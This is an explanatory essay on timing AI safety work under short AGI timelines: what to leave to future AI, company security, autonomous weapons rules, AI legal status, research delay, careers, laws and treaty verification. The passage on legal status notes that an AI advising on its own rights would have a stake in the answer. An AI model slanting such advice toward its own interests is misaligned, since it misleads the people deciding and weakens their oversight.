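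Growth in the field gives reasons both to focus on the near term and to look further ahead. According to Forethought, the effective altruism community, to which many AI safety researchers belong, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate it would be between two and six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. One more researcher would matter less in 2035, but money invested and students recruited now would have had time to multiply.

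### What can people leave to better AI?

Some long projects may be unnecessary because later AI could do them quickly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people should start on a problem now if it will arise, or the best chance to deal with it will pass, before AI can help. Otherwise, early work adds little. For example, AI that is good at discovering drugs would soon achieve far more than people had by searching for new medicines by hand.

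Opportunities can pass early because precedents are hard to change once set. Countries are working out rules for autonomous weapons now, and those rules could affect how many drones they build later. The main treaty on outer space has lasted almost sixty years with hardly any change. Opportunities can also pass early because preparation is slow. Negotiating a treaty takes years, and even a superintelligence might not speed it up much. People also need time to learn enough to make good decisions, and leaders who take office before AI takes off may still be in office during the takeoff.

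The test depends on the later AI being trustworthy, so nobody can use the test to justify postponing all alignment work. It also depends on officials being able and willing to use the AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that purchasing rules or worries about data could keep AI out of government at the critical moment. Removing those obstacles now would let AI help sooner, and a few months could matter a great deal.

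Most real tasks have a part that has to start early and a part that can wait:

| Task | Start early | Leave until AI is better |
|---|---|---|
| Security at AI companies | Protected buildings, limits on staff access, and other measures that take years | Much of the search for software flaws |
| Rules for military AI | Basic limits, and human responsibility for attacks | Detailed standards for weapons that do not exist yet |
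| Legal status of AI systems | Temporary rules that lawmakers can reverse | A final decision on whether any AI deserves rights |

The need for security arises first. Hobbhahn notes that the security measures a company needs when it automates its research may take a few years to develop, although they may not feel necessary today. If the company waits for better AI to design them, thieves could steal its most dangerous model in the meantime. AI can still help with the parts that are quick to change. Hobbhahn wants companies to give their security staff each new model about three months before outsiders get it, so that the staff can use it to find weaknesses.

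Military rules are urgent mainly because early rules set precedents. Governments at a UN conference agreed on November 21 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). They have not decided whether the rules will be binding. Weak rules could shape what armies consider normal for decades, and countries that have already built large drone forces would be less willing to give them up.

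The legal status of AI systems is the best candidate for partial delay. Whether an AI can have interests of its own is a hard scientific and philosophical question, and better AI might help answer it. But MacAskill and Moorhouse include digital minds among the problems where some opportunities to act will close early, since a first law or court ruling may be hard to undo. Putting expiry dates on early laws would keep the question open. An AI asked about its own rights would have a stake in the answer, so people need independent ways to check its advice.

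### When should research wait?

*You should delay engineering-heavy research* applies similar reasoning to individual projects. It compares research to space travel, where a probe launched in 2040 could overtake one launched in 2025 because its engines would be better. If AI halves the time needed for programming every year, a project that takes twelve months of programming today will take three months if it starts in two years.

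Waiting would save nine months of work, but the result would arrive in month 27 instead of month 12. Unlike a space probe, which can't change its engine in flight, a research team can also adopt better tools halfway through a project. Delay therefore makes sense when programmers' time is scarce and the result is not urgent, but not for research that has to influence a decision next year. It also makes no sense for studies that need long records, because AI can't recover data that nobody gathered.

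Theoretical research raises the opposite problem, since people may have no hope of finishing it in time. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) argues that an unfinished theory can still be useful, because AI researchers could take it over. The better people understand a line of research, the better they can direct AI towards it and judge where it should go next. Without such work, they would have to rely more on the AI's judgement.

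In the comments on the essay, Nikola Jurkovic replied that someone has to decide to spend computing power on the idea. The leaders of AI companies may never do that for a theory they don't respect, so researchers also need to make their work credible. Another commenter answered that outsiders could use public models. That works only while companies keep selling access to their best systems and outsiders can afford enough of it. A third, Charbel-Raphaël, thought short timelines probably make long-range research about ten times less useful, since the same hours could go into safety work on existing systems or into policy. Nesov shows that such research keeps some value, but someone who could do either kind of work would need another reason to choose theory.

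### Careers, research, laws and treaties

*Policy career planning* argues that the next one to four years will be critical and that people should plan their careers around them. It describes the usual approach as earning about 2 "impact points" a year for more than thirty years, which makes it sensible to spend the early years on qualifications. If the next four years are critical, a plan that leaves most of its benefit until later would achieve very little, since four years at 2 points a year come to only 8 of about 60 points. The advice suits people who can already take an influential job. A school pupil can contribute little by 2028, and so loses less by preparing for 2040.

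Different parts of a research programme can have different horizons. A test of a current model may be useful within months, while a new theory may take a decade unless AI finishes it sooner. Researchers can reduce the risk of being late by publishing usable results along the way. If project B yielded 1 unit a year from its third year until completion, it would have some value even with a point of no return in year 5.

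A law becomes useful when officials can enforce it, which may be long after it passes. Delaney notes that people who consider the current US administration unusually unlikely to regulate AI have a reason to plan for later dates. But on Kokotajlo's March forecast, a law delayed until the next president takes office would have at least a 28% chance of coming too late. Legislators could shorten the delay by passing rules now that take effect only when AI reaches a stated level of ability.

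Treaties usually need the most time. Governments had discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years before they agreed in November to draft rules, and their experts have two more years to write the text. If a treaty on superintelligence took that long, it would come too late for all three dates in the invented example. Fear could make governments move faster, as *AI 2040* assumes in its plan for a US–China agreement, but they would still need a way to check compliance.

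Work on verification can therefore be worthwhile well before a treaty is politically possible. In the interview that Wiblin summarises, Ord describes how the US and the Soviet Union sawed bombers in half and left them on the runway for the other side's spy planes to see. He says people come up with such solutions only after thinking about a problem for a long time.

New evidence should move these horizons, though different evidence matters for each:

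| Work | Signs that should shorten the horizon | Signs that should lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Career | AI replaces the junior jobs in which people gain experience | People keep the final say in companies and government |
| Research programme | AI leads more AI research, and each new model speeds it up further | AI keeps struggling with work that has no checkable answer |
| Law | Officials can no longer do without AI systems they cannot check | Enforceable limits on AI development take effect |
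| Treaty | Rivals could secretly overtake one another in less time | Inspectors can reliably track chips and research |

A single piece of news rarely justifies a new plan. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) says he recorded a video about why experts expected AGI later than before, but opinion swung the other way before he published it. Anthropic's revenue was then growing at an annualised 8,400%. In the third quarter it grew by about 47% over the previous quarter, or less than 400% a year, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). Wiblin considers the gap between tidy tasks and messy real-world work one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. AI that could run a shop or café well without help would be a better reason to shorten plans than another high score in mathematics.

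*Enough about AI timelines* advises people who change strategy whenever a new model comes out to choose work that would be useful across many timelines. If they can't, they can decide in advance how much a forecast must change before they switch. In the invented example, someone choosing between the projects could ignore news that cut the chance of the point of no return coming in year 15 from 30% to 25%, but should choose A if the chance fell to 10%. Someone who had already spent four years on B should finish it, because neither B nor a newly started A would be ready in time if the point of no return came in year 5, and if it came in year 15, B would yield 27 units and A only 10.
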